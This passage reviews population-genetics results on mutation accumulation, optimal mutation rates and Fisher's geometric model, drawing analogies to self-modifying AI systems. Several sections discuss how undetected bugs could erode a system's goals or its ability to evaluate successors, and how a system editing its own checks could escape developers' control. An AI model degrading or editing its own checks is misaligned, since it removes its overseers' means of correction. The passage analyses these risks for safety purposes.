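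Lansch-Justen and colleagues found that a larger carrying capacity (K) delays extinction only logarithmically, whereas doubling the mutation rate roughly halves the time to extinction. Extinction comes fastest when each mutation does an intermediate amount of harm, because selection removes very harmful mutations efficiently and very mild ones take a long time to add up.

In mutational meltdown, genetic drift gets stronger as a population shrinks, so more harmful mutations become established and shrink it further. In *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations*, Mawass, Matheson and colleagues (2026) describe a second feedback loop, mutational drought, in which a smaller population also produces fewer beneficial mutations. They modelled a sexual population with 100 harmful mutations for every beneficial one, using estimates of harm from human genetic data. In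 a stable environment, populations of fewer than about 3,700 went into decline. Close to that size, losing individuals affected the supply of beneficial mutations 85% as much as it affected the accumulation of harmful ones. When the environment was changing, even slowly, drought usually mattered more than meltdown. If this carries over to self-modification, a developer who responds to accumulating errors by trying fewer candidate changes will also find fewer repairs.

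### What slows or stops the ratchet

Recombination can reverse a click of Muller's ratchet. If one parent's only harmful mutation is near the start of the genome and the other's is near the end, their child can inherit the undamaged half of each. This works as long as each site is still undamaged in at least one genome in the population. Even large sexual populations can decline, because some mutations do so little harm that selection cannot reliably remove them. Mawass and colleagues note that biologists call this decline Ohta's ratchet.

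Back mutations can also repair damage, and compensatory mutations can offset it with a change elsewhere in the genome. Both become more common as damage accumulates, because there is more to repair. Goyal, Balick and colleagues (2011) find in *Rare beneficial mutations can halt Muller's ratchet* that this leads to a stable balance. A population less fit than this balance point has many possible repairs and gains fitness, while a fitter one has few and loses fitness.

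Goyal and colleagues calculated that the ratchet stops if just 2% of mutations are beneficial in a population where Ns is about 1,000 and U/s is about 8. Those conditions are close to the U = 0.5 example above, where Ns is 500 and U/s is 10. Harmful mutations still arise 49 times as often as beneficial ones, but selection removes most of the harmful ones and helps the beneficial ones spread. The calculation assumes that beneficial and harmful mutations have effects of the same size.

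In an earlier experiment that fits this theory, Silander and colleagues found that populations of a virus that infects bacteria settled at fitness levels that depended on population size. For populations of 100 to 200, the theory requires between 2% and 0.2% of mutations to be beneficial, which Goyal and colleagues found consistent with the rates inferred from the experiment.

### Changes with no effect on fitness

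Large populations resist Muller's ratchet much better than small ones, but size gives no protection to a trait that has no effect on fitness. Kimura and Ohta showed that such a trait changes at the mutation rate u, because a larger population produces more mutations but each has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over. Johri, Pouyet and Charlesworth (2026) note in *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations* that an average of uT neutral mutations therefore become established at each site over T generations.

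The result can fail if some positions in a population produce more mutations than others and also differ in their chance of spreading them. Allen, Sample and colleagues (2014), in *The molecular clock of neutral evolution can be accelerated or slowed*, proved that the rate can then lie anywhere from zero to just under Nu. It approaches the maximum if a single position supplies all the others and most reproduction happens there, because nearly every new mutation then takes over. In the lining of a mouse's small intestine, by contrast, where the roughly 250 cells in each pit descend from about five stem cells that turn over slowly, neutral mutations accumulate at about a tenth of the usual rate.

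Many AI systems may be built from one base model. If tests missed a change to that model, every system built from it would inherit the change, whereas the same change to one of those systems would usually not spread to the others.

### Unused abilities in *E. coli*

Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment shows this kind of decay in bacteria. Since 1988, his group and its successors have grown 12 populations of *Escherichia coli* in flasks where glucose is the only sugar. Every day they move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, which allows six to seven generations a day. After 20,000 generations, the bacteria's competitive fitness on glucose had risen by about 70%. Some populations had also become mutators, with defects in DNA repair that can raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold.

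An earlier study had found that the populations were losing the ability to use other foods. Many lost the same abilities early on, which suggested that adaptation to glucose was directly causing the losses. That study measured respiration with a dye. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the test and noticed that it showed a decline even on glucose, where the bacteria had clearly improved. They therefore measured growth directly, thawing bacteria from generations 20,000 and 50,000 and comparing them with the ancestor on a range of carbon sources. Each count below is one strain on one carbon source:

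| Generation | Strains | Faster growth than the ancestor | Slower or no growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Non-mutators | 118 | 58 |
| 20,000 | Mutators | 47 | 41 |
| 50,000 | Non-mutators | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000 | Mutators | 39 | 115 |

By generation 50,000, five of the seven mutator strains grew more poorly than the ancestor, or not at all, on almost every alternative food. One of the two exceptions had become a mutator late. The other lived partly on material from dead cells, so it was probably still using abilities that the rest did not need.

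Vaughn Cooper, a co-author of the earlier study, accepted the new evidence and explained in *The Origins of Specialization* (2014) why the decay took so long to appear. The ancestor gained only about one mutation per thousand generations, so even if every mutation were neutral, about 20 would become established in 20,000 generations. He still attributed some early losses to side effects of adaptation. *Inactivation of a Mismatch-Repair System Diversifies Genotypic Landscape of Escherichia coli* reports a shorter experiment in which mutators even grew better than normal strains on other foods, which also suggests that the damage takes time.

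Some of the damage depended on temperature. The experiment runs at 37°C, but at 30°C the mutators from generation 50,000 did better relative to the ancestor in 98 cases and worse in only 37. Non-mutators showed no such pattern. In 35 of the 61 cases where mutators had lost the ability to grow on a food, they regained it at 30°C. Leiby and Marx suggest that the mutations made proteins less stable, so the proteins failed at 37°C but still worked at lower temperatures.

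If unused abilities decay through random mutation, those that depend on more DNA should decay faster, but Leiby and Marx found no significant relationship between the two. They also acknowledge that only testing mutations one at a time could show what caused each loss. Still, the difference between mutators and non-mutators is strong evidence that the mutation rate matters. *Mutator genomes decay, despite sustained fitness gains, in a long-term experiment* (2017) reports that the mutator populations' DNA also decayed rapidly, even as they kept adapting to their environment.

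### Yampolskiy's argument about software

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a similar argument about AI, comparing mutations to bugs in software that repeatedly rewrites itself. Bugs that don't affect performance are hard to detect, so they could pass from version to version and build on one another. With enough of them, the software might malfunction, evaluate its successors incorrectly or break down completely.

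Biological evidence supports the first part of this argument. If no check can detect a bug, checking more versions will not remove it, just as a larger population does not protect an unused trait. The *E. coli* results also show that performance on the selected task can improve while other abilities decay. In an AI system, the functions most at risk would be those that tests rarely exercise, such as emergency procedures, and perhaps goals that no test measures.

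The idea of a critical mass requires the further assumption that bugs which are harmless alone can cause failures in combination. Neutral changes accumulate steadily, and nothing in the neutral result implies that they suddenly become dangerous. If pairs of bugs can cause failures, though, the danger can grow much faster than the number of bugs. As an invented example, if any two bugs have a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious failure together, ten bugs form 45 pairs and the chance of failure is below 0.5%. A hundred bugs form 4,950 pairs, which raises the chance to about 39%, and with 200 bugs it is about 86%.

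Haigh's model keeps s fixed however many mutations accumulate, but a system that evaluates its own successors could damage its ability to do so, which would in effect lower s. In Haigh's formula, reducing s from 0.05 to 0.01 while U stays at 0.1 has the same effect as raising U to 0.5, and the expected number of undamaged genomes falls from about 1,350 to less than one. Worse evaluation would also let more bugs into the evaluator, creating a feedback loop like the one in mutational meltdown.

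Yampolskiy also asks whether some code, such as encoded goals and the module that verifies changes, must stay the same across versions. He compares such code to stretches of DNA that are nearly identical across related species. Selection preserves those stretches by removing organisms with harmful changes to them, whereas a developer could deny a system permission to edit its own checks.

His argument about bugs is one paragraph long and doesn't include a mathematical model, a rate at which bugs arise or an estimate of how many would be too many. It also leaves out repair. Programmers and AI systems fix bugs on purpose, so repairs could easily make up more than the 2% of changes that stopped the ratchet in Goyal and colleagues' example. But that calculation relies on selection favouring each repair, which selection cannot do if the tests it is based on don't detect the bug.

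## The mutation rate at which improvement is fastest

The error threshold and Muller's ratchet limit how much mutation a population can tolerate, but they don't explain why any mutation would be useful. In a constant environment, it may not be. According to the University of New Mexico's *Mutation Rate Evolution*, Liberman and Feldman proved that the mutation rate would evolve to zero in such an environment if organisms were physically able to copy perfectly. But if a population can still improve, its fitness rises fastest at an intermediate mutation rate. With too few mutations, it spends most of its time waiting for a good one, and with too many, the good ones end up in damaged genomes and disappear.

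### Why the best rate is above zero

Motoo Kimura described the opposing pressures on mutation rates in 1967. Selection against harmful mutations favours variants that copy more accurately. But a population with a higher mutation rate may adapt faster because it produces more beneficial mutations, and accurate copying probably takes more time and energy. Lafond and colleagues find good evidence for the latter only in RNA viruses. In HIV, for example, faster versions of the copying enzyme make more errors.

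In 1970 Egbert Leigh worked out the best rate for an infinite population without recombination in a changing environment. The reasoning is easiest to follow at one site. Suppose that the favoured letter there switches every T generations. Each switch favours the few members of a lineage that already have the new letter, and their share is proportional to u. For the rest of the cycle, mutation at this site only does harm, and a fraction 1 − u of copies escapes it in each generation. Over a whole cycle, the lineage's growth therefore depends on u through the factor

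u(1 − u)^T ≈ u × e^(−uT)

which is largest when u is about 1/T. If the environment changes every 1,000 generations, the best rate is one mutation per 1,000 copies of the site. The best mutation rate in Leigh's model equals the rate of environmental change.

Allen Orr's result of 2000 doesn't need a changing environment, only a continuing supply of possible improvements. Orr also assumed no recombination, and supposed that a typical beneficial mutation helps less than a typical harmful one hurts. A beneficial mutation that arises in a damaged genome cannot get away from the damage, which outweighs the benefit, so the mutation dies out. Only those that arise in undamaged genomes have a lasting effect. By Haigh's formula, undamaged genomes make up a fraction e^(−U/s) of the population if nearly all mutations are harmful and each costs s. Since beneficial mutations arise in proportion to U, the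 speed of adaptation is proportional to

U × e^(−U/s)

This has the same form as Leigh's expression and is largest when U = s. If harmful mutations differ in how much they reduce fitness, s becomes the harmonic mean of those reductions, which gives the mildest mutations the most weight. When half of them reduce fitness by 10% and half by 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% but the harmonic mean is 1.8%, so the best rate is 0.018 mutations per genome. More beneficial mutations would speed up adaptation without changing the best rate.

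The formula also shows how much a population loses by missing the best rate:

| Mutation rate as a multiple of the best rate | Speed of adaptation as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

A mutation rate twice or half the best one slows improvement only a little. Larger errors do more harm when the rate is too high. A rate ten times too low still gives a quarter of the best speed, while a rate ten times too high gives almost no improvement. If self-modification followed a similar curve, a developer who did not know the best rate should err on the low side.

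Some RNA viruses seem to be close to their optimum. *From Molecular Genetics to Phylodynamics* gives average rates of 0.66, 0.37 and 0.45 mutations per genome for three groups of viruses. These are slightly above the rate at which its model predicts the fastest evolution, but not significantly so. In the first group, tripling the mutation rate would slow evolution about 48-fold. By Orr's formula, a drop that steep would imply an optimum of about 0.27 mutations per genome.

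Researchers agree less on how the best rate depends on population size. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* starts from Orr's result and concludes that larger populations should have a lower optimum. Mutations that reduce fitness by less than 1/Ne are practically neutral, so selection in a larger population also acts against milder mutations, which lowers the harmonic mean. With one of the paper's distributions of harm, where the average reduction in fitness is 1%, the optimum is about 0.0013 for an Ne of 10,000 and 0.00013 for an Ne of a million.

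Jiang, Mu and colleagues (2010), in *Impacts of mutation effects and population size on mutation rate*, found that the average severity of harmful mutations, which alone sets the optimum in Orr's formula, made almost no difference to the winning mutation rate in simulations without recombination. They divided a population into ten equal groups with different values of U, from 0.0001 to 0.1, and let the groups compete until only one was left. The most frequent winner had a U of 0.003 in a population of 10,000 and 0.02 in a population of ten million. Raising the share of beneficial mutations from 1% to 10% raised the winning U from 0.01 to 0.03, and raising their average benefit from 0.5% to 3% raised it from 0.005 to 0.05.

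The two results probably differ because they measure success differently. Orr's formula gives how fast a population adapts in the long run, when it already has its full load of harmful mutations. In Jiang and colleagues' contests, a group could win for good by producing a strong beneficial mutation early. Raising the average benefit from 0.5% to 3% shortened the average contest from about 1,100 generations to 210. In a small population, beneficial mutations are rare, so a group with less damage can win before one appears. The best mutation rate for winning a contest therefore may not be the best rate for a population without competitors.

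### How many changes must be improvements?

Woodcock and Higgs took a different approach to the optimum in the last part of *Population Evolution on a Multiplicative Single-Peak Fitness Landscape*, where they considered what happens when a fraction p of all mutations is favourable. If k of a genome's L genes are in the wrong state, p is k/L, because only a mutation in one of those k genes can help. A population at the peak has a p of zero, and a random sequence has a p of about one half. Woodcock and Higgs kept p constant, which assumes a genome so long that p barely changes even when k changes a great deal. As in the rest of their paper, each unfavourable gene multiplies fitness by 1 − s.

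They simulated a population of 100 with s = 0.2. When p was 0 or 0.10, fitness fell at every mutation rate they tried, and faster as U increased. When p was 0.12 or 0.14, fitness rose at low values of U, rose fastest at an intermediate value and fell at high values. They concluded that p has a critical value, close to 0.11 in this example. Below it, the best policy is to mutate as little as possible, and selection lowers the mutation rate. Between the critical value and one half, the best rate is above zero, and selection tends to raise a rate that is too low. They excluded values of p above one half because such a population would be less fit than a random sequence.

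Woodcock and Higgs note that the critical fraction varies with N and s but do not give a formula. When mutations are rare, a rough one is easy to derive. If each mutation takes over or disappears before the next arises, fitness holds steady when favourable and unfavourable mutations take over equally often. An unfavourable mutation's chance of taking over is about e^(−2Ns) times that of a favourable one, so the break-even point is

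p / (1 − p) ≈ e^(−2Ns)

For N = 10 and s = 0.05, about 27% of mutations must be favourable. For N = 100 and the same s, one in 22,000 is enough. The required share falls as the population grows or selection strengthens.

For Woodcock and Higgs's example, this formula gives a fraction that is practically zero, not 0.11. The difference probably arises because they simulated values of U around one, where many mutations are present at once and interfere with one another. At a much lower rate, a population with a p of 0.05 should still improve, but too slowly to show up on the same scale. So 0.11 is better understood as a limit for fairly high mutation rates than for all rates.

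In an AI system, p would be the share of proposed modifications that improve it, before any check removes the bad ones. Since these proposals are not random, p could be far higher than in a genome. It should still fall as the system uses up the easy improvements, so a number of changes per version that worked well early on could later be too high.

### Bacteria with engineered mutation rates

Biologists can test these predictions by altering the genes for the enzymes that copy and repair DNA. Loh, Salk and Loeb (2010), in *Optimization of DNA polymerase mutation rates during bacterial evolution*, made 66 strains of *E. coli* with different versions of one copying enzyme. The strains grew about equally well, but their copying accuracy ranged from a thousand times worse than normal to a thousand times better. When they competed for 350 generations in two environments, strains with higher mutation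 rates than normal (mutators) won most often, although strains with the normal rate sometimes did. Because the winners did not grow faster to begin with, Loh and colleagues attribute the mutators' success to their better chance of producing beneficial mutations.

A longer experiment gives a less favourable picture of very high rates. Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, built four strains with values of U from 0.00034, the normal rate, to 0.036. They grew eight populations of each for about 3,000 generations, diluting every culture 100,000-fold each day. The table gives average gains in fitness, which they measured by maximum growth rate:

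| Starting mutation rate relative to normal | Gain after 1,000 generations | Gain after 3,000 generations | Final mutation rate as a share of the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | 0.7 | 206% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 49% |
| 22 | 0.40 | 1.1 | 87% |
| 139 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 18% |

The strain with the highest mutation rate was ahead after 1,000 generations and last after 3,000. Most of its populations that finished with low fitness had improved at first and then lost their gains. Anyone who stopped the experiment after 1,000 generations would have recommended the highest rate, and a developer who judges a pace of self-modification by its early results could make the same mistake.

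The exact position of the optimum is uncertain. The gains after 3,000 generations have standard errors of about 0.2, and the 22-fold strain began much less fit than the others, which gave it more room to improve. The eight populations with the highest rate are not independent tests, because they shared some mutations that had arisen before Sprouffske and colleagues separated them. Two of these populations failed to grow in any of 96 stressful environments, as did their ancestor. Sprouffske and colleagues compared the decline with several theoretical models, none of which predicted so large an effect at a U of only 0.036.

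*Evolutionary Dynamics of Asexual Hypermutators Adapting to a Novel Environment* (Ho, Behringer and colleagues, 2021) found no benefit from a mutation rate 140 times normal. The team grew *E. coli* for 900 days in a nutrient-rich broth, where bacteria can specialise in different foods, and tried three sizes of daily transfer. At each size, mutator and normal populations gained about the same amount of fitness. The mutators' rates had moved back towards normal by the end, which may partly explain the result.

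Higher mutation rates do better when bacteria urgently need a particular improvement. Shibai, Izutsu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation*, exposed a normal strain and 12 mutator strains, with mutation rates about six to 400 times normal, to five antibiotics. Each day for nine days, the team moved cells from the highest drug concentration in which they had grown well to a fresh set of concentrations. Resistance increased roughly in proportion to the mutation rate, except in the strain with the highest rate. That strain adapted significantly more slowly than other strong mutators to two drugs that stop bacteria from growing, but not to three drugs that kill them. The experiment lasted only about 70 generations, which was too short to reveal a late decline like the one Sprouffske and colleagues found.

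### When the mutation rate can evolve

People chose the starting mutation rates in these experiments, but in nature mutation rates evolve, because the genes for copying and repair also mutate. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) tested whether natural selection alone produces the best rate, using digital organisms in the Avida software. Each run began with 3,600 identical programs, each 100 instructions long, that could only copy themselves. The environment rewarded 77 logic functions, and each one that a program evolved doubled its running speed, so it reproduced faster.

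Clune and colleagues first tried 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome, with 50 runs of about 15,000 generations at each. The best rate by the end was 4.641. Less than 1% of copies are free of errors at this rate, so the programs must have tolerated many of their mutations. The best rate rose during the runs. The lowest rate was best before generation 50, a rate of about 2.2 was best from then until generation 230, and 4.641 was best after that.

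They then made the mutation rate heritable, with small random changes from parent to offspring, and started populations either above or below the optimum. Rates that began at 10 fell through the optimum and ended far below it. Rates that began at 0.001 rose for a while but stayed more than a hundredfold too low. Final fitness, on a base-10 logarithmic scale, was much lower in both cases:

| Mutation rate | Final log-fitness relative to the ancestor |
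|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.641 | 14.45 |
| Free to evolve from 10 | 4.61 |
| Free to evolve from 0.001 | 1.23 |

On this scale, the populations with the fixed rate ended about seven billion times as fit as the better of the two evolving groups. Clune and colleagues found that the evolved rates were still too low when they repeated the experiment with a different ancestor, different numbers of rewarded functions and a fluctuating environment. The same happened when they changed how often and how far the mutation rate could move, and when they made increases more likely than decreases.

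The researchers showed why by mixing programs that mutated at the best long-term rate with otherwise identical programs that did not mutate. In all 50 runs, the programs that could not mutate drove the others extinct within 40 generations, even though they could never improve. Programs with rates of 1.0 and 2.154 also beat those with the best long-term rate every time, within 800 generations. Harmful mutations reduce fitness immediately, but a beneficial one may take so long to appear that the lineage that would have produced it has already died out.

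Clune and colleagues suspected that the shape of the fitness landscape made this wait so long. On a rugged landscape, valleys of low fitness separate a peak from higher ones, and a population may need several mutations to cross them. Woodcock and Higgs had already suggested that this could trap a population with a low mutation rate on a poor peak. To test the idea, Clune and colleagues built a much simpler landscape in which they could add a valley and control its width. Each genome had ten sites, each holding one of two instructions, and fitness depended only on how many copies of one instruction the genome contained. That instruction was beneficial in one season and harmful in the next, and the seasons changed every 300 generations, so populations always had something to adapt to. They created a valley by assigning the lowest possible fitness to genomes with intermediate numbers of that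 instruction.

When there was no valley or only a narrow one, mutation rates evolved close to the optimum, whether they started above or below it. In these cases, populations with evolving rates did slightly better than populations with the best fixed rate. As the valley widened, the best fixed rate rose but the evolved rate fell, until the two were orders of magnitude apart.

Another set of contests isolated the effect of waiting for a genome to cross a valley. On a landscape with a valley three steps wide, the best mutation rate was 0.24. Clune and colleagues put equal numbers of genomes with rates of 0.24 and 0.06 on the lower peak and let them compete for 300 generations. Genomes with the higher rate won 149 of 250 contests, those with the lower rate won 24, and 77 contests had no winner. When a single genome with the higher rate started on the far side of the valley, genomes with that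 rate won 242 contests and those with the lower rate won none.

A lower mutation rate that wins only about one contest in ten can still prevail, because every change of season starts another wait for a beneficial mutation. If the chance were the same each time, the probability of the lower rate winning at least once in 50 seasons would be above 99%. Once it wins, beneficial mutations are even rarer, so the next wait is longer and an even lower rate can then win.

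Programmers who use simulated evolution to solve engineering problems had run into the same difficulty. Self-adjusting mutation rates worked on simple test problems but usually ended up too low on complex ones, where Clune and colleagues expect a high fixed rate to do better in many cases. If an AI system could set its own rate of change, and its developers kept whichever version scored best in the next round of tests, that rate might also end up too low. This would slow progress, though a developer mainly concerned with preserving what already works might not mind.

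Clune and colleagues' results cast doubt on the idea that selection has matched natural mutation rates to the pace of environmental change. Jiang and colleagues infer such a match from DNA-based microbes, which all have a U of about 0.0034 despite very different genome sizes. In Sprouffske and colleagues' experiment, too, the normal rate was lower than the rates that gave the largest gains. Clune and colleagues also doubt that RNA viruses have high mutation rates mainly because these speed up adaptation, and think the burden of accurate copying is a better explanation. They did not study the effect of population size in their simulations, though it could change the optimum and the width of valley that matters.

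### How mutators spread and why rates fall again

Selection usually favours accurate copying, but mutators take over some populations of bacteria and yeast by hitchhiking. A mutator produces more beneficial mutations than its rivals, and it spreads along with any that succeed unless recombination separates it from them.

A mutator's harmful mutations take time to build up, so its full disadvantage appears later. In a population without recombination, that disadvantage per generation is roughly equal to the number of extra harmful mutations it causes per genome, regardless of how harmful each one is. *Mutation bias and GC content shape antimutator invasions* (Couce and Tenaillon, 2019) uses an estimate of 0.0002 harmful mutations per genome per generation for normal *E. coli*. A mutator with 100 times that rate would eventually be at a disadvantage of about 2%. If each harmful mutation reduces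 fitness by 3%, the disadvantage is only about 0.5% after ten generations and 1.9% after 100. A single beneficial mutation that raises fitness by 5% would outweigh even the full disadvantage.

In Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli*, mutation rates rose in some populations and later fell in at least one. Within 8,500 generations, three of the 12 populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times the original. Lafond and colleagues report that these three then adapted faster over the next 40,000 generations than the six populations that kept the original rate. In another population, a mutation in the gene *mutT* raised the rate 150-fold after about 25,000 generations. Within roughly another 10,000 generations, two mutations had arisen independently in a second gene, *mutY*, each halving the rate to about 75 times the original.

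Mutation rates fall again because a well-adapted population has fewer large improvements left to find, while harmful mutations keep arising. Couce and Tenaillon estimate that a 150-fold mutator produces about 0.03 harmful mutations per genome. Halving that number gives an antimutator an advantage of up to 1.5%, enough to spread in a large population. The experiment's website, The LTEE, describes the harm to fitness and the benefits for future evolution as being on very different scales. A mutator can therefore take over long before the harm becomes decisive, and its population can keep adapting afterward.

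Couce and Tenaillon simulated antimutators that restored the normal mutation rate in a well-adapted population. These generally spread faster when the existing rate was higher, but the kind of mutation also mattered. Defects in different repair genes cause different errors, some less damaging to proteins. A strong mutator with mild errors can therefore last longer before being replaced than a weaker one with severe errors. A population can also reduce the damage while keeping its high rate. *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria* describes bacteria from a mouse's gut in which one change to a copying enzyme raised the mutation rate 1,000-fold and a second change to the same enzyme restored the carriers' fitness.

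The mutation rate can rise and fall with the need for improvement. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* describes *E. coli* adapting to increasing concentrations of ethanol. As the concentration rose, very high mutation rates appeared repeatedly, then declined rapidly once the bacteria had adapted. The researchers identified cell death as the main force behind these fast changes.

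Hitchhiking depends on the mutator staying with the mutations it causes. *Elevated mutation rates are unlikely to evolve in sexual species* simulated populations in a changing climate. With complete linkage, where recombination never separated the mutator from those mutations, high mutation rates evolved if at least 25% of mutations were beneficial. Without linkage, 50% had to be beneficial, which is much less realistic.

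Hitchhiking could also occur in self-modifying AI systems. Suppose one version of a system uses a less careful process for changing itself and also happens to contain a valuable improvement. Developers who adopt the whole version because of its score also adopt the less careful process. They can avoid this by copying only the improvement into the existing system, much as recombination separates a beneficial mutation from the mutator that produced it.

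### Runaway mutation rates

If one mutator can spread by hitchhiking, a stronger one could arise among its descendants and spread in the same way. Gerrish and colleagues argued in 2007 that this process can reinforce itself in populations without recombination. Each increase in the mutation rate produces more beneficial mutations, and the next mutator spreads with one of them before its own harmful mutations have built up. Eventually the rate becomes so high that adaptation stops. Beneficial mutations still arise, but the lineages that have them accumulate harmful mutations too quickly to benefit. The process could continue until mutational meltdown drives the population extinct.

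Returning to a lower rate may also be hard, because repair genes are easier to break than to restore. In a lecture, Sniegowski, one of Gerrish's co-authors, connected the question with the observation that asexual species tend not to last long.

A high mutation rate can destroy a population. Clifford Zeyl and colleagues genetically raised the mutation rates of 12 yeast populations, and Lafond and colleagues report that two of them died out within 2,900 generations. Because the researchers raised the rates themselves, the extinctions are evidence for the last stage of Gerrish and colleagues' argument but not for the rise in mutation rate that leads to it.

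There is some evidence that mutation rates can keep climbing. Shibai and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which *E. coli* that already had one defective repair gene evolved under antibiotics, and repeatedly gained mutations in other genes that raised the rate further. A runaway increase seems most likely under strong selection of this kind, where particular mutations greatly improve fitness.

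Elsewhere, high rates have tended to fall, as they did in Sprouffske and colleagues' fastest-mutating strain and in Ho and colleagues' mutators. Clune and colleagues note that Gerrish and colleagues' prediction of a runaway seems to assume a smooth fitness landscape. They expect no runaway on a rugged landscape, where long waits between improvements favour low rates. Even on their simplest landscape, which had no valleys, rates that started too high fell to near the optimum and stayed there, though this was a limited test with only ten sites and two seasons. For a runaway to continue, each new mutator must produce another large improvement before its harmful mutations outweigh its advantage, and such improvements become harder to find as a population adapts.

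## How large a single change should be

A mutation rate measures how often changes occur, not how much each one alters an organism. Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, analyzed the size of changes separately in 1930. Engineers later faced the same problem when they wrote programs that search for solutions by trial and error, and mathematicians have exact answers for some of these programs.

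### Fisher's geometric model

Fisher modeled an organism as a point in n-dimensional space, where each dimension is an independent trait with a best value. Fitness falls as the point's distance z from the optimum grows. A mutation moves the point a distance r in a random direction, so it usually alters every trait a little.

Let θ be the angle between the mutation's direction and the direct route to the optimum. The new distance z′ follows from trigonometry:

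z′² = z² − 2zr cos θ + r²

The mutation helps only if cos θ is greater than r/(2z), so a longer step needs a better direction. In a space with many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the route, and cos θ is close to a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. The chance that a mutation helps is therefore

1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

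With 100 traits and a distance of 1 from the optimum, extremely small steps help almost half the time, a step of 0.1 helps about 31% of the time, and a step of 0.4 helps about 2% of the time. With 10,000 traits, a step of 0.1 helps about once in 3.5 million tries. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016) write in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* that a mutation has an appreciable chance of helping only if its size divided by the distance to the optimum is below about 1/√n, where n is the number of traits. Fisher concluded that complex adaptations must evolve in small steps.

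### Why middling steps contribute most

Motoo Kimura pointed out in 1983 that Fisher had left out genetic drift. A new beneficial mutation starts as a single copy, and its chance of surviving is about twice its fitness advantage. A mutation that raises fitness by 1% therefore dies out about 98% of the time. Small mutations are more likely to be beneficial than large ones, but drift eliminates most of the small beneficial ones.

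Tenaillon (2014), in *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*, gives a formula for the speed of adaptation that multiplies the supply of beneficial mutations by their chance of survival and the fitness they add. It assumes that mutations are rare enough not to interfere with one another. For n = 100 and z = 1, with fitness falling as e^(−z²/2), it gives these results:

| Step size r | Chance that the mutation helps | Speed of adaptation as a share of the maximum |
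|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.185 | 18% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 68% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 2% |

More than four in five mutations are harmful at the best step size. A population whose mutations all had a nearly even chance of helping would adapt about 50 times more slowly.

The best step is proportional to z, so it shrinks as the population approaches the optimum. Allen Orr showed in 1998 that, over a sequence of improvements, the average step size falls by a nearly constant proportion from one step to the next, so a population makes a few large changes early and many small ones later.

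### The cost of complexity

In 2000 Orr used the same model to show that organisms with more traits adapt more slowly, which he called the cost of complexity. Tenaillon describes it as a triple cost because fewer mutations are beneficial, those that are have smaller effects and so are less likely to survive drift, and the survivors add less fitness. By the formula behind the table, going from 100 traits to 200 without changing the step size cuts the speed of adaptation to about a fifth of what it was. Reducing the step size to suit 200 traits raises the speed only to a quarter of the original.

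More traits also lower the fitness at which a population finally settles. When mutations are rare, drift reduces fitness by about 1/(4N) per trait, where N is the effective population size. With 100 traits and an effective population size of 1,000, the total loss is about 2.5%. In Tenaillon's calculation, step size affects how quickly the population reaches this level but not the size of the loss.

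### How well the model fits real organisms

Experiments support the prediction that badly adapted organisms have more ways to improve than well-adapted ones. Tenaillon reports that up to 20% of mutations were beneficial in very unfit strains of a virus that infects bacteria, whereas researchers detected none in very fit strains. In 1999 Burch and Chao found that small populations of a similar virus, which started with a harmful mutation, recovered through many small improvements. Combined mutations can also overshoot. In bacteria with a costly foreign gene, several mutations each raised fitness by reducing the gene's activity, but pairs of them reduced it too far.

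The number of traits is much harder to estimate. One method, which uses the spread of mutations' effects on fitness, gives about 0.5 for bacteria, 1 for yeast and 3 for a nematode worm. A second method gives 3 for one species of bacteria and 26 for another, and a third gives 10 and 40 for two viruses. A virus is simpler than a worm, so these methods must be measuring different things. Tenaillon suggests that the lowest figures reflect how many traits a typical mutation affects, not how many the organism has.

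Fisher's assumption that every mutation affects every trait is probably wrong. Large studies that reduced the activity of individual genes suggest that only a few mutations affect many traits. *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* (Yıldırım and James, 2026) compared mice, fruit flies and yeast. The more complex species adapted more slowly, as Orr predicted. Within a genome, however, adaptation tended to be fastest in genes under intermediate selective constraint. The model also predicted the effects of mutations better when complexity was defined for single genes instead of whole organisms.

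In *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, Welch and Waxman (2003) examined whether the cost of complexity might disappear if each change affected only one part of an organism. Tenaillon, drawing on their work, concludes that some cost always seems to remain, because few of the possible changes lead towards the optimum when there are many dimensions.

For a self-modifying AI system, n may be the number of separate functions its score depends on, which could be far smaller than the number of weights. Tenaillon describes an experiment in which Le Nagard and colleagues evolved artificial neural networks of different sizes to reproduce simple and complicated curves, then estimated n for each. The estimates depended more on the difficulty of the task than on the size of the network. If n were the number of weights, almost no blind change would help.

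Fisher's model assumes a smooth fitness landscape with a single peak, and it fits worst where the real landscape is different. *Nonlinear Fitness Landscape of a Molecular Pathway* describes a rugged landscape with strong interactions between traits. The model also predicts that stress does not change the average interaction between random pairs of mutations, but *Epistasis decreases with increasing antibiotic pressure but not temperature* reports that these interactions weakened as the antibiotic dose rose.

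A population with a fixed set of possible mutations can get stuck before reaching the top of even a smooth fitness peak. Hwang and colleagues show that each available mutation may overshoot the optimum, leaving the population at a local peak where no single change helps. The number of these local peaks grows exponentially with the number of available mutations.

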